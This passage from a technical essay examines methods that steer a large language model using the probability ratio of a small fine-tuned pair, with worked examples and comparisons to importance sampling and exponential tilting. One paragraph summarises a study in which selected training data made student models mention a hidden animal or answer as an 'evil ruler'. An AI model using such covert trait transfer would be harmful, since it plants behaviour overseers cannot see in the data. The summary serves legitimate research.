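Only the second term depends on m. It is a penalty that is zero when m = m_R and positive otherwise, so m_R is the only optimum. This optimum is the starting model with each response's probability multiplied by exp(R/λ) and then renormalised.

The argument then runs this result backwards. Start with a pretrained model p and a fine-tuned model p_ft, and *define* the reward as λ log(p_ft/p). The optimum for that reward is p × (p_ft/p), which is p_ft. Every fine-tuned model is thus the optimum for some reward, even if its training involved no reward at all. On this view the pretrained probabilities contain what the model learned in pretraining, and the reward contains what it learned in fine-tuning. Mitchell and colleagues then take the reward from a small pair and give it to a larger pretrained model. With λ = 1, the optimum is proportional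 to p_L × p+/p−, which is the reweighting rule. (The derivation concerns whole responses, which in practice they approximate by normalising at every token.)

We can run the result backwards for any two models that give nonzero probability to the same texts. If we paired a pretrained English model with one whose weights had been scrambled, the log ratio would still be a reward for which the scrambled model is the optimum. The representation is an identity, so we can't use it to learn how fine-tuning behaves at different model sizes. The directly tuned large model also has an implied reward, log(p_D/p_L), but the derivation does not require it to equal log(p+/p−). Two rewards have the same optimum whenever they differ only by a constant for each prompt. The transfer condition, stated for whole responses, requires the large and small rewards to agree up to such a constant.

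### What the optimality result guarantees

*Logit Grafting* (2026) gives the rule a similar foundation. With a small post-trained model and its base version as the pair, the paper shows that the steered distribution is the unique optimum of a reward objective with a KL penalty. This gives the strength α a meaning. If the reward is log(p+/p−), the objective is

(average of log(p+/p−) under q) − (1/α) × KL(q‖p_L)

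so raising α from 1 to 2 halves the penalty for moving away from the large model.

In the film example at α = 1, leaving the large model unchanged scores −0.60 on this objective. Always choosing *brilliant* scores −0.76, because the gain in reward is smaller than the penalty. The steered distribution scores −0.22, the best possible. Any other distribution with an equally high average log ratio must therefore have a larger KL divergence from the large model, so the rule changes the large model no more than the reward requires.

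However, the proof works for any reward. If we used the number of letters in each token as the reward, the reweighted model would be the unique optimum for a preference for long words. Optimality therefore doesn't show that log(p+/p−) is the right reward for the large model.

The same algebra gives the loss from using the wrong reward. *How to post-train on a surrogate* shows that a model's shortfall on the true objective is proportional to its KL divergence from the true optimum. Here the true reward is log(p_D/p_L), its optimum is p_D, and with λ = 1 the steered model's shortfall is KL(q‖p_D). This is zero only when the transfer condition holds. With the invented figures for p_D above, the shortfall is 0.03, compared with 0.63 for the large model without steering. A slightly wrong reward can therefore still remove most of the shortfall, though experiments are needed to measure how much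 it removes in practice.

### Comparing the changes directly

In *Cross-model Control*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three models on the same 52,000 instructions with answers written by GPT-4. Two were Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights, and the third was a Mistral model with 7 billion weights and a different vocabulary. They ran one question, "What causes the northern lights?", and one fixed answer through every model before and after tuning, and measured how much each token's log-probability changed at each position. They took the 100 highest-scoring tokens at each position in one model, sorted them by their change in that model, and plotted the other model's changes in the same order. The two plots looked much alike, with high values on the left and low values on the right.

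One question is weak evidence, so the researchers also measured the distance between the movements on 50 test instructions, using the Sinkhorn divergence, which is based on how far points must move to turn one collection into another. The distance was between 0.66 and 1.05 for two models tuned on the same instructions, and between 3.38 and 4.76 when the second model was trained on school mathematics problems instead.

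The choice of training data thus mattered much more than the choice of model. But this is far from showing that the transfer condition holds. The models differed in size by less than a factor of two, whereas steering often spans a factor of ten or more. The Sinkhorn divergence also matches points to minimize the total distance between them, so it doesn't check that the same token moved in both models. And a difference between models that is small compared with the gap between general instructions and arithmetic may still change which token the model produces.

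Wu and colleagues' main experiment gives a better idea of what transfers. They kept the 7-billion-weight Llama model fixed and trained a 110-million-weight model until the sum of the two models' scores fitted the instruction data. They then added the tiny model's scores to those of other models. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same tiny model by itself and used its expert ratio in the ordinary way. The figures below are win rates against an older OpenAI model, as judged by GPT-4.

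| Large model | Unchanged | With the expert ratio of a 110-million pair | With a 110-million correction fitted to the 7-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 4.2% | 8.5% | 30.4% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 5.3% | 10.5% | 39.0% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 11.6% | 8.6% | 49.8% |

A network of 110 million weights was evidently big enough to express a useful correction. The expert ratio did badly because it reflected what a 110-million-weight model learns from the instructions, which is not what the larger models needed. But a correction fitted to the 7-billion model also worked on one ten times as large, so those two models must have needed fairly similar changes. The correction still did not match direct tuning, which took the 13-billion model to 75%. Wu and colleagues did not have enough memory to tune the 70-billion model directly.

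In emulated fine-tuning, if a small pair and a large pair of models had the same implied reward, replacing one pair with the other while keeping the starting model fixed would make no difference. Mitchell and colleagues found that this replacement mostly changed how helpful the answers were. Enlarging the pretrained model mostly improved factual accuracy. The implied reward in their chat models therefore depends on size.

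### Reinforcement learning as a favourable case

Small and large models may change in more similar ways when they are trained by reinforcement learning. Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *RAST*, proposed that such training mostly brings out reasoning habits the pretrained model already has, such as checking a step or going back to try another route. If so, training should change the probabilities in much the same way at every model size. They used Qwen 2.5 models trained on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning alone, without example answers to imitate.

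In 50 solutions written by the trained 32-billion-parameter model, the pretrained 32-billion-parameter model's top choice matched the written token at about 95% of positions. This makes the transfer condition less demanding, because at most positions the large model needs little correction and the small pair only has to avoid changing its choice. Similarly, *Logit Grafting* reports that steering changed between 4% and 13% of the generated tokens, mostly where the model's probabilities were spread over many options.

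Ouyang and colleagues also compared the logit differences of pairs of various sizes on these solutions, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated. Transfer worked better between pairs with more similar differences. On MATH500, a set of competition-style problems, the pretrained 32-billion-parameter model solved 68.6% and its directly trained version solved 81.3%. Differences from a 14-billion pair closed 95% of that gap, those from a 7-billion pair 82%, and those from a 1.5-billion pair 40%. The last figure is probably too low, because the 1.5-billion model was trained with a different prompt. On five of the six tests, the 7-billion pair closed a larger share of the gap for a 14-billion model than for the 32-billion one. The researchers suggest that a large difference in capability may hinder transfer.

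Cosine similarity has a weakness here because adding a constant to every logit changes the cosine without changing any probability. Suppose training changes the logits of three tokens by (−1, 1, 0) in one model and by (1, −1, 0) in another. These changes are exact opposites, so their cosine is −1. If training also adds 5 to every logit in both models, the cosine becomes 0.95. Subtracting each model's average logit change before comparing would remove the problem. Cosine similarity also counts every token in the vocabulary, including the great majority that the large model would never produce.

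A high score doesn't require a close match to the directly trained model either. With steering, the 32-billion-parameter model's top choice matched the trained model's token at 96.4% of positions, up from 95.2%. Steering removed only about a quarter of the disagreements, even though the best pair of small models recovered nearly all of the accuracy on problems from the same set. The steered model can reach a correct answer by a different route from the trained model's.

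Changes from reinforcement learning may be easy to transfer because they are simple. In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the effect of this training by adding one fixed list of numbers to the internal activity of each chosen layer at every token. On most tasks, this recovered over 85% of the gain from full training. It worked much worse when the model being imitated had not been trained by reinforcement learning. The experiments moved changes between versions of one model, not between sizes, so they show that the changes are simple but not that they carry over to a larger model.

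### A possible reason for the likeness

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, offer a theory of why different models might change in similar ways. It concerns *system prompts*, which are standing instructions placed before a conversation. They propose that a language model's log-probabilities are approximately *log-linear*:

log P(response, given system prompt and user's prompt) ≈ ψ(system prompt) · φ(user's prompt, response)

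Here ψ and φ each turn text into a list of numbers, and the dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the products. φ is assumed to reflect statistical relationships in natural text, which would make it roughly the same in every model and keep it fixed during fine-tuning. Under this assumption, training changes only ψ for the empty system prompt, and the log-probability of a response changes by (change in ψ) · φ.

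If two models had the same φ and training changed their ψ by the same amount, each response's log-probability would change by the same amount in both models, and the transfer condition would hold for whole responses. The theory gives some reason to expect a shared φ, but less reason to expect an equal change in ψ, because that change depends on how much each model learns.

They tested the theory by selecting data. In one experiment, they gave a "teacher" model a system prompt professing a love of some animal. They took a large set of prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and removed every example that mentioned the animal. Of the examples where the system prompt increased the teacher's preference for the preferred answer, they kept the 5% with the largest increase. They then trained a "student" on these examples without the system prompt, and it began to mention the animal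 in answers about budgeting or teamwork. In another experiment, training on data selected with a teacher of 1 billion weights led larger students from other model families to answer as an evil ruler about as often as if they had been instructed to, or more often.

The effect crosses between architectures but often weakens a great deal. Aden-Ali and colleagues correlated the change that training made in a student with the change that the system prompt makes in the same student. When an OLMo model with 1 billion weights served as both teacher and student, the correlations for ten animals were between 0.47 and 0.57. With a Qwen teacher of 8 billion weights and the same OLMo student, they were between 0.03 and 0.14, and the student mentioned the animal in 3.2% of its answers instead of 29.9%. A direct comparison of φ across models found close agreement in a few main directions and much less in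 the rest.

This is at best indirect support for steering. A student that trains on selected data learns its own change, and a weak tendency can add up over tens of thousands of examples. Steering applies the small model's change directly, so if the ratio is wrong at the token that determines the answer, the large model cannot correct it by learning.

### Where the condition should fail

Facts are the clearest case. Suppose tuning targets a staff directory, and both pretrained models give the right surname a probability of 0.001 after "The head of logistics is". Direct tuning might raise this to 0.9 in the large model, while the small expert, which can store fewer names, reaches only 0.05. The expert ratio is then 50, and the steered model gives the right surname a probability of about 5%. Raising α to 2 would increase this to 73%, but would also square every other ratio. If the small expert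 has learned only that *some* surname belongs there, it raises the probabilities of all surnames by the same factor, and changing α cannot favor the right one over the others.

Facts that the large model learned in pretraining are much less of a problem. The small pair only has to leave the odds between competing answers unchanged, as it does in Mitchell and colleagues' example of the cellist's birthplace.

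Skills can fail to transfer even when both models train on the same reward. At the optimum, training multiplies a token's probability by a factor proportional to the average of exp(R/λ) over the continuations the *starting model* might write. Suppose exp(R/λ) is 10 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one, and the first token of a solution commits the model to either trial and error or algebra.

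| Starting model | Success after trial and error | Success after algebra | Average of exp(R/λ) for each | Effect of training on the odds of trial and error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | 2% | 1.9 and 1.18 | multiplied by 1.6 |
| Large | 70% | 95% | 7.3 and 9.55 | multiplied by 0.76 |

Training makes the small model favour trial and error because it can rarely finish the algebra, but the same training would make the large model favour algebra. The expert ratio therefore pushes the large model towards its weaker method, even if both models learn perfectly from the same reward.

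The ratio also carries over corrections that the large model doesn't need. Small models tend to repeat themselves, and one effect of fine-tuning may be to suppress this. Suppose training lowers the small model's probability of repeating a name from 0.5 to 0.1, which divides the odds by 9. If the large model already repeats names at a sensible rate of 0.2, and direct training would leave that rate alone, steering cuts it to less than 0.03, so the text lacks names where they belong. Similarly, training a small model to say "I'm not sure" in response to questions it would otherwise get wrong means that steering makes the large model more likely to say this too, even for questions it could answer correctly. Unneeded corrections may have contributed to the 70-billion-parameter model's drop from 11.6% to 8.6% in Wu and colleagues' comparison. They believe a model of that size needs only small adjustments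 to follow instructions, but they did not examine which tokens caused the drop.

Someone who can't tune the large model can check for some of these failures by tuning a model at each of two smaller sizes and comparing the tuned-to-untuned probability ratios on tokens that the large model makes likely. If the ratios change substantially between 1 and 7 billion weights, they will probably keep changing up to 70 billion. Agreement between the two sizes is less informative, because the large model may have a skill that both small ones lack.

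## Comparing the rule with importance sampling, for one token

Importance sampling and the rule both multiply a distribution by a ratio of two probabilities. In importance sampling, this ratio is called an *importance weight*, and its denominator must be the distribution being multiplied. The rule multiplies p_L by the expert ratio, whose denominator is p−, so the expert ratio is not an importance weight for p_L.

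### How importance sampling works

Suppose a pollster wants the average income in a city where students are 10% of adults, but 40% of the people who answered her survey are students. She can correct for this by counting each student as 0.25 of a person (10% divided by 40%) and everyone else as 1.5 (90% divided by 60%). Importance sampling makes the same correction for any pair of distributions. The *target* is the distribution we want to know about, the *proposal* is the one that supplied the samples, and each sample x gets the weight

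w(x) = target(x) / proposal(x)

If f(x) is the quantity to average, such as income, the justification takes one line:

sum of target(x) × f(x) = sum of proposal(x) × w(x) × f(x)

The left side is the average of f under the target. The right side is the average of w × f under the proposal, which we can estimate by sampling from the proposal.

In the three-token film example, p_L = (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) and p+ = (0.20, 0.70, 0.10) for *boring*, *brilliant* and *long*. Suppose we want to know how often the small expert writes *brilliant*, but we only have samples from the large model. The weights p+/p_L are 0.286, 3.5 and 1. Ten samples should contain about two *brilliant*s, which gives an estimate of 2 × 3.5 / 10 = 0.70, the right answer. If they contain three, the estimate is 1.05, which is impossible for a probability. Over many repetitions the estimates average 0.70, so statisticians call the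 method *unbiased*.

All this depends on the *support condition*, which requires the proposal to give some probability to everything the target can produce. If the large model never wrote *brilliant*, we couldn't estimate how often the expert does, however many samples we drew from the large model. Softmax gives every token a positive probability, so a complete next-token distribution meets the condition. But many programs sample only from the most probable tokens, giving the rest a probability of zero.

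The *self-normalised* version divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of samples. With three *brilliant*s, six *boring*s and one *long*, the estimate becomes 10.5/13.2, or 0.79. Estimates of a probability now lie between 0 and 1, and we need to know the weights only up to a constant factor, because the factor cancels. But the estimate is biased. With a single sample, the weight cancels and the estimate averages 0.20, the large model's own probability. The average is 0.33 with two samples and about 0.62 with ten, and it approaches 0.70 as the number of samples grows.

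We can also use the weights to draw approximate samples from the target. We draw several candidates from the proposal and pick one at random, with probability proportional to its weight. This is called *resampling*, and it has the same bias when there are few candidates.

### Matching the parts

Mitchell and colleagues use the term to set emulated fine-tuning apart from contrastive decoding, an earlier method that subtracts a small model's scaled log-probabilities from a large model's. They write that their work differs by "interpreting this log probability difference as a log-importance weight". Their weight is p_L/p−. The table follows the common description, which applies p+/p− to the large model:

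| Part | Importance sampling | Reweighting rule at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution that the weights apply to | Proposal | p_L |
| Numerator of the weight | Target | p+ |
| Denominator of the weight | Proposal | p− |
| What gets a weight | Each sample | Every token in the vocabulary |
| Normalisation | Optional | Always |
| Result | An estimate of an average under the target | The distribution q |

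The two methods have the same form, and they coincide when p_L = p−, the case in which q equals p+.

The expert ratio is an importance weight if the proposal is the small baseline rather than the large model. It converts the baseline's distribution into the small expert's. Importance weights always average 1 under their proposal, and the expert ratios do so under the baseline: 0.6 × 1/3 + 0.3 × 7/3 + 0.1 × 1 = 1. Under the large model they average 0.8, which is the normaliser in the film example. A normaliser other than 1 therefore shows that the large model and the baseline differ in that context, although they can also differ when it equals 1.

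Mitchell and colleagues' version has the same mismatch. It applies the ratio p_L/p− to the small expert, but that ratio is the correct importance weight for converting the small baseline into the large model.

### Why the method needs the "wrong" denominator

The importance weights that turn the large model's distribution into the small expert's are 0.286, 3.5 and 1, whereas the expert ratios are 0.333, 2.333 and 1. Using the importance weights would defeat the purpose of steering, because p_L cancels in p_L × p+/p_L = p+, leaving the small expert's distribution whichever large model we start from. We would run a 70-billion-parameter model at every token to get the output of a 7-billion-parameter one. The expert ratios instead give (0.292, 0.583, 0.125), which still reflects the large model's preference for *boring*.

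The difference matters more when the large model gives the right answer a much higher probability than the small ones do. Suppose a question has two candidate answers, and the large model gives the right one probability 0.9 and the wrong one 0.1, while both small models give them 0.4 and 0.6. The extra training didn't change these small-model probabilities, so both expert ratios are 1 and the large model's probabilities stay the same. The correct importance weights for reaching p+ are 0.44 and 6, and applying them makes the wrong answer more probable than the right one.

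### A full count instead of a sample

Importance sampling exists because some sums have too many terms to compute. A next-token distribution has only tens of thousands of terms, and each of the three models scores all of them in one pass. The program computes every product and the normaliser directly, then draws one token from q. That draw is random, but q itself contains no sampling error. (Rounding aside, q is exact.)

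We could instead apply the expert ratios by resampling candidates from the large model, but the steering would be weaker. With one candidate, the probability of *brilliant* stays at 0.20. It rises to 0.31 with two candidates and to about 0.52 with ten, compared with 0.583 under the full rule. The expert ratios are the same in every case, so the difference comes from the number of candidates.

### No correction for a poor ratio

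On a more charitable reading, the target is the directly tuned large model. The correct weight is then p_D/p_L, and the expert ratio estimates it from a smaller pair of models. The estimate is correct, up to a constant that normalisation removes, exactly when the transfer condition holds.

This reading explains why the method can work, but the method lacks the guarantee that makes importance sampling useful. In importance sampling, as long as the support condition holds, a poor proposal makes an estimate noisier without changing the value it converges to, so more samples can make up for it. More samples can't make up for a poor expert ratio, because samples from the large model weighted by their expert ratios converge to q, however far q is from p_D. Only better information about p_D would help, such as a small pair whose change more closely resembles the large model's.

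### Exponential tilting

Statisticians have a name that fits the rule better. *Exponential tilting* takes a distribution p, a function h that scores each outcome, and a number θ, and forms

p(v) × exp(θ × h(v)) / (the sum of the same product over all outcomes)

The reweighting rule has this form, with p_L as the distribution, log(p+/p−) as the score and the strength α as θ. The definition doesn't require h to contain p, so it is not an error to have p− in the denominator instead of p_L. The strength can take any value, including a negative one, whereas an importance weight has no adjustable exponent. The definition also doesn't specify a target distribution, so it doesn't guarantee that the rule reaches one.

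Raising α always raises the average log ratio under the steered distribution, unless all tokens have the same ratio. The normaliser M(α) is the sum of p_L(v) exp(α h(v)). The first derivative of log M(α) is the average of h under the steered distribution, and the second is the variance of h. The variance is positive unless all tokens have the same ratio, so the average rises with α. In the film example, the average log ratio is −0.60 at α = 0, 0.17 at α = 1 and 0.66 at α = 2. The log ratio comes from the two small models, so a higher average doesn't guarantee better text.

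The distribution that maximizes a reward with a KL penalty is also a tilt, with the reward as h. *When All Rollouts Fail* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives a one-token tilt this way, using a teacher model's probability for each token as the score instead of a log ratio.

Using a log ratio whose denominator *does* match the starting distribution leads to a different kind of method. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *β-OPSD*, train a student model to imitate a teacher, which is the same model with the reference solution to each problem in view. They tilt a reference model, such as a copy of the student, by log(teacher/reference). At a strength of 1 the reference cancels and only the teacher remains, just as p_L cancels under the correct importance weights. At lower strengths the result lies between the two:

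reference^(1−θ) × teacher^θ, normalised

In the film example, this gives (0.441, 0.441, 0.118) halfway from p_L to p+. Xu and colleagues found that an intermediate target was easier to learn from. A 1.7-billion-parameter student trained this way averaged 53.3% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 47.3% when it imitated the teacher directly. A method of this kind has to keep θ below 1 to preserve anything of the reference. Steering preserves the large model's contribution even at full strength, because its ratio comes from the two small models.

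### Weighting training data: ATLANTIS

Some methods do aim for genuine importance weights. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ATLANTIS*, use a small pair to decide how much each training example should count when they fine-tune a large model. Their target is an ideal distribution of responses, p*, that nobody can sample from or compute. If the training responses came from the small expert, the correct weight would be p*/p+. To estimate it, they assume that

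p*/p_L ∝ p+/p−

This is the transfer condition with p* in place of p_D. Rearranging it gives p*/p+ ∝ p_L/p−, the same ratio that emulated fine-tuning treats as an importance weight. If the responses came from the large model instead, the correct weight would be p*/p_L. The assumption replaces that weight with the expert ratio p+/p−. The ATLANTIS paper calls this the "influence weight".

The responses in the experiments came from OpenHermes-2.5, an existing instruction dataset, rather than from either model. The published algorithm weights each response by p_L × p+/p−, the steering rule's unnormalised score. An exact importance weight would also divide by the response's probability under the process that produced OpenHermes, but that probability is unknown. The derivation therefore only loosely justifies the weights used in the experiments.

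The gains over ordinary fine-tuning were mostly small. In AlpacaEval, a judge model compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline. Against an easy baseline, the win rate rose from 77.6% to 80.4% for Llama 2 13B, from 72.6% to 75.4% for Qwen2 7B, and from 72.7% to 76.3% for Gemma 2 9B. Against a hard baseline, it rose by 0.1 to 1 percentage points. Each experiment used one random seed, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

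A test with exchanged weights casts some doubt on their accuracy. Liu and colleagues trained Gemma 2 with weights from the Qwen2 pair and Qwen2 with weights from the Gemma 2 pair. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the exchanged weights raised Gemma 2's win rate from 20.3% to 25.0% in head-to-head comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, but lowered Qwen2's from 25.6% to 21.6%. The two pairs disagreed about whether an example's weight should be above or below 1 for 46.8% of examples. Two unrelated sets of weights, each above 1 half the time, would disagree for 50%. With so little agreement, it's hard to attribute Gemma 2's gain to accurate estimates of a single ideal distribution.

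### Training a module to supply the weights

The Residual Alignment Model is closer to textbook importance sampling. *Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models* (Liu, Liu et al., NeurIPS 2025) uses the large model as the proposal and the distribution of desired responses as the target. The correct weight is the target probability divided by the large model's probability, so the denominator is the proposal, as in importance sampling. A single small language model, the *residual aligner*, learns to estimate this weight up to a constant. Multiplying the estimate by the large model's probabilities gives the aligned distribution.

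Training raises the aligner's probability for the desired responses and lowers it for responses that the large model wrote. The decrease is a substitute for dividing by the large model's probability. A coefficient between 0 and 1 scales the decrease, and values from 0.00001 to 0.1 gave similar results. At 0.00001, the aligner learns almost entirely by ordinary fine-tuning, so it approximates the target rather than the target divided by the large model. The results therefore don't show that the aligner has learned a good importance weight.

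To generate text, the large model proposes several candidate tokens from the most probable part of its distribution. The aligner resamples one of them with probability proportional to its own probabilities. This procedure introduces the sampling error that the steering rule avoids, and discarding the improbable tokens breaks the support condition. Liu and colleagues accept some bias in exchange for more stable weights.

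The experiments tested the aligner on large models with brief training, just enough to make them end their replies properly, and on large models with full fine-tuning. The figures below are length-adjusted win rates, with GPT-4 as the judge. The reference answers were GPT-4's for general instructions and the dataset's own summaries for summarisation.

| Large model | Aligner | General instructions, without and with aligner | Summaries, without and with aligner |
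|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion, brief training | 1 billion | 7.7%, 8.3% | 65.7%, 70.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion, full fine-tuning | 1 billion | 8.6%, 10.6% | 70.1%, 71.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion, brief training | 3 billion | 12.5%, 15.4% | 59.8%, 61.9% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion, full fine-tuning | 3 billion | 17.5%, 17.9% | 66.9%, 71.6% |

The aligner helped in every row, but part of the improvement could come from sampling being less random rather than from better weights. For aligners with fewer than 7 billion parameters, the program used the aligner only where its predictions were close to the large model's (a KL divergence of at most 0.1), and otherwise kept the large model's choice. Multiplying two nearly equal distributions roughly squares the probabilities, which makes the most probable tokens even more likely.

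### Sampling from a blend and weighting back

In reinforcement learning, a student model learns from its own attempts at problems. If every attempt at a hard problem fails, it has no success to learn from. Zhang, Hans and colleagues (February 2026) proposed *logit fusion* to address this. At every token, the program blends the student's logits with those of a stronger teacher and samples from the blend. Importance weights correct for the teacher's influence, and the teacher's share of the blend shrinks during training. The blend is the proposal and the student is the target. The program can compute both, so it can calculate the weight student/blend exactly for each token.

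Suppose the student gives a useful step a probability of 0.02 and the teacher gives it 0.80. A blend that is a plain average of the two gives the step 0.41, so its weight is 0.02/0.41, or about 0.05. The step appears about 20 times as often as it would under the student alone, but each appearance counts for about a twentieth as much.

Averaging logits can produce much larger weights than averaging probabilities. An equal average of probabilities is never less than half the student's probability, so the weight can't exceed 2. Suppose there are only two tokens, the student gives each a probability of 0.5, and the teacher gives one of them 0.001. Averaging the logits gives that token a probability of 0.031 and a weight of about 16.

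Xu and colleagues, who include two of the researchers behind logit fusion, tested a similar method that averages probabilities. They trained the 1.7-billion-parameter student with five schedules for the teacher's share and measured its accuracy at four points in training. The best of the 20 results on the 2024 AIME was 54.2%, compared with 46.1% for standard self-distillation and 50.0% for the student before any training. Choosing the best of 20 overstates how well the method would do in ordinary use. Sampling from the student alone, with the same kind of training target, reached 53.3%. Xu and colleagues made that their default because running two models nearly doubles the computation needed for generation and the importance weights add variance.

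Wang and colleagues' method, PICO, restricts the student's choices instead of blending probabilities. After eight failed attempts at a problem, it generates one more, keeping only tokens that both the student and a teacher given an expert solution rank highly. These extra attempts produced a verified correct solution for up to 80% of the problems on which every ordinary attempt had failed. PICO divides each kept token's probability by Z, the total probability the student gives to the kept tokens. Each token's importance weight is therefore Z, adjusted for any later change in the student. These weights don't fully correct for the restriction, because the student gives some probability to the tokens that PICO removes. When Z is 0.8, the weights average 0.8 instead of 1.

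Importance sampling can also recover the unsteered large model's distribution from steered text, with q as the proposal and the unsteered model as the target. The weight is p_L/q, which at α = 1 equals the normaliser divided by the expert ratio. In the film example the weights are 2.4, 0.343 and 0.8. The steered model writes *brilliant* with probability 0.583, and 0.583 × 0.343 recovers the large model's 0.20. This reweighting is exact whether or not the transfer condition holds, because it uses q only as a source of samples and doesn't assume that q matches the directly tuned model.

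## From one token to a whole text

The steered distribution q follows the reweighting rule exactly at each position. However, sampling a text one token at a time from these distributions does not produce the distribution given by applying the same rule to whole texts.

*Per-token sampling*, which steering methods use in practice, normalises afresh at every token. The *text-level target* comes from multiplying the probabilities of complete texts and normalising only once:

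target(y) = P_L(y) × R(y) / S

Here P_L(y) is the large model's probability for the complete text y, R(y) is the product of the expert ratios of the tokens in y, and S is the sum of P_L(y) × R(y) over all possible texts. Mitchell and colleagues' reward argument concerns whole responses, so it leads to this target. The strength α is 1 below unless stated otherwise.

### A normaliser at every token

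At a position where the text so far is x, the normaliser is

Z(x) = sum over v of p_L(v) × r(v)

This is the average of the expert ratio, weighted by the large model's probabilities. It equals 1 wherever the large model and the small baseline have the same distribution or the extra training changed nothing. It is above 1 when the large model puts more probability than the baseline on tokens that the training promoted, and below 1 in the opposite case. In the film example it was 0.8, because the large model gave *boring* a higher probability than the baseline did.

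When α is not 1, the normaliser is the large model's average of r^α, which can differ from 1 even if the large model and the baseline are identical. In the film example, replacing p_L with p− gives a normaliser of 1.8 at α = 2.

Per-token sampling divides by a normaliser at each of the N tokens in a text, so it produces the text y with probability

q(y) = P_L(y) × R(y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_N)

Dividing the text-level target by this gives

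target(y) / q(y) = (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_N) / S

S is the same for every text, so the two distributions are identical only if the product of normalisers is also the same for every text. When the product varies, as it usually does, per-token sampling gives texts with a product above S a lower probability than the text-level target does, and texts with a product below S a higher one.

The gap depends on how much the product varies between texts, so it should be smaller when the two small models differ at few positions. The Qwen Pilot Team's measurements suggest that pairs trained by reinforcement learning differ in this way. Small differences can still add up over a long text.

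### The factor missing from each step

Suppose the text so far is x and we want the probability of the next token v under the text-level target. We add up the target probabilities of all texts that begin with x followed by v. All of these texts share the factor p_L(v) × r(v), and the factors for x are the same whichever token comes next, so they cancel. What remains is a sum over the ways the text could continue:

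target(v, given x) ∝ p_L(v) × r(v) × F(v)

F(v) is the product of the expert ratios along a continuation, averaged over the continuations the large model would write after v. Tan, Ji and colleagues (2026) prove this for a closely related rule in *Beam Search as Test-Time Self-Distillation via Counterfactual Contexts* and call F the *future correction*. Their rule uses one model in place of the large model and the two small ones. The model's predictions after a sentence announcing a response with excellent reasoning serve as p+, and its predictions after a sentence announcing wrong reasoning serve as p−. The proof does not depend on where p+ and p− come from, so it also covers a pair of small models.

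At each later position p_L × r equals q × Z, so F(v) is also the average product of the normalisers Z that follow v when per-token sampling generates the rest of the text. The ordinary rule in effect sets F to 1 for every token. This is correct at the last token, where nothing follows, and harmless wherever F is the same for all the candidates. Anywhere else, the rule leaves out how the choice of token affects later normalisers.

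In this example, each text has two tokens. The first is *a* or *b*, and all three models give each a probability of 0.5, so both expert ratios are 1. The second is *c* or *d*. After *a*, the probabilities of *c* and *d* are (0.9, 0.1) in the large model, (0.1, 0.9) in the small baseline and (0.5, 0.5) in the small expert. The expert ratios are 5 for *c* and 0.556 for *d*, and the normaliser is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0.556, or 4.56. After *b*, all three models give *c* and *d* equal probabilities, so the normaliser is 1.

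| Text | P_L | R | P_L × R | Per-token sampling | Text-level target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a c* | 0.45 | 5 | 2.250 | 0.494 | 0.81 |
| *a d* | 0.05 | 0.556 | 0.028 | 0.006 | 0.01 |
| *b c* | 0.25 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.09 |
| *b d* | 0.25 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.09 |
| Sum | 1 | | 2.778 | 1 | 1 |

Per-token sampling begins with *a* half the time, while the text-level target does so 82% of the time, because the future corrections are 4.56 for *a* and 1 for *b*, and 4.56/5.56 is 0.82. The two methods differ only in how often they choose a first token that leads to a high ratio later. Their probabilities for the second token are the same, and after *a*, both choose *c* 98.8% of the time.

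Calculating F exactly would require covering every possible continuation, which is impractical for texts of ordinary length. Tan and colleagues give an upper limit on the error from leaving it out. They measure the error by the total variation distance between the steered distribution and the correct one, which is the largest difference in the probability the two give to any set of tokens. With n tokens still to come, this distance is at most tanh(n × α × m), where m is the largest absolute log ratio that can occur and tanh rises from 0 towards 1. If α is 1 and no ratio differs from 1 by more than about 10%, so that m is 0.1, the limit is 0.10 with one token to come but 0.9999 with fifty. Since the distance cannot exceed 1 anyway, the limit is useful only near the end of a text.

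### When there is no text-level target

The text-level target exists only if S is finite, and it need not be. Suppose that at every step the probability of continuing the text, as opposed to ending it, is 0.9 in the large model, 0.8 in the small baseline and 0.96 in the small expert. The expert ratio is 1.2 for continuing and 0.2 for ending. The combined weight of all texts that continue for n tokens and then stop is

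(0.9 × 1.2)^n × (0.1 × 0.2) = 1.08^n × 0.02

Each extra token multiplies this weight by 1.08, so longer texts always have more total weight than shorter ones. The sum over all lengths is infinite, so dividing by it is impossible.

Per-token sampling does not have this difficulty. The normaliser at each step is 1.08 + 0.02 = 1.1, so the steered model continues with a probability of 1.08/1.1, or 0.982. Its texts do end, after an average of about 54 tokens, compared with 9 for the large model, 4 for the baseline and 24 for the expert.

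*Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) points out that the sum is finite if the scores multiplied into the model's probabilities have an upper bound. Some ideal pairs of small models meet this condition. For the earlier pair, no text could have a ratio above 10, so S cannot exceed 10 either. The inverted ratio is also bounded if the expert learned from a corpus with the content mixed in. Real networks don't match their training text exactly, so their ratios are not guaranteed to have an upper bound.

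Limiting the length of texts makes S finite, as in Tan and colleagues' proof, which assumes a fixed length. But the limit may then determine most of the outcome. In the example above, with a cap of 100 tokens, the text-level target puts about 80% of its probability on texts that reach the cap. Per-token sampling puts 16% on such texts, and the small expert alone puts under 2%.

### An experiment with physicists and authors

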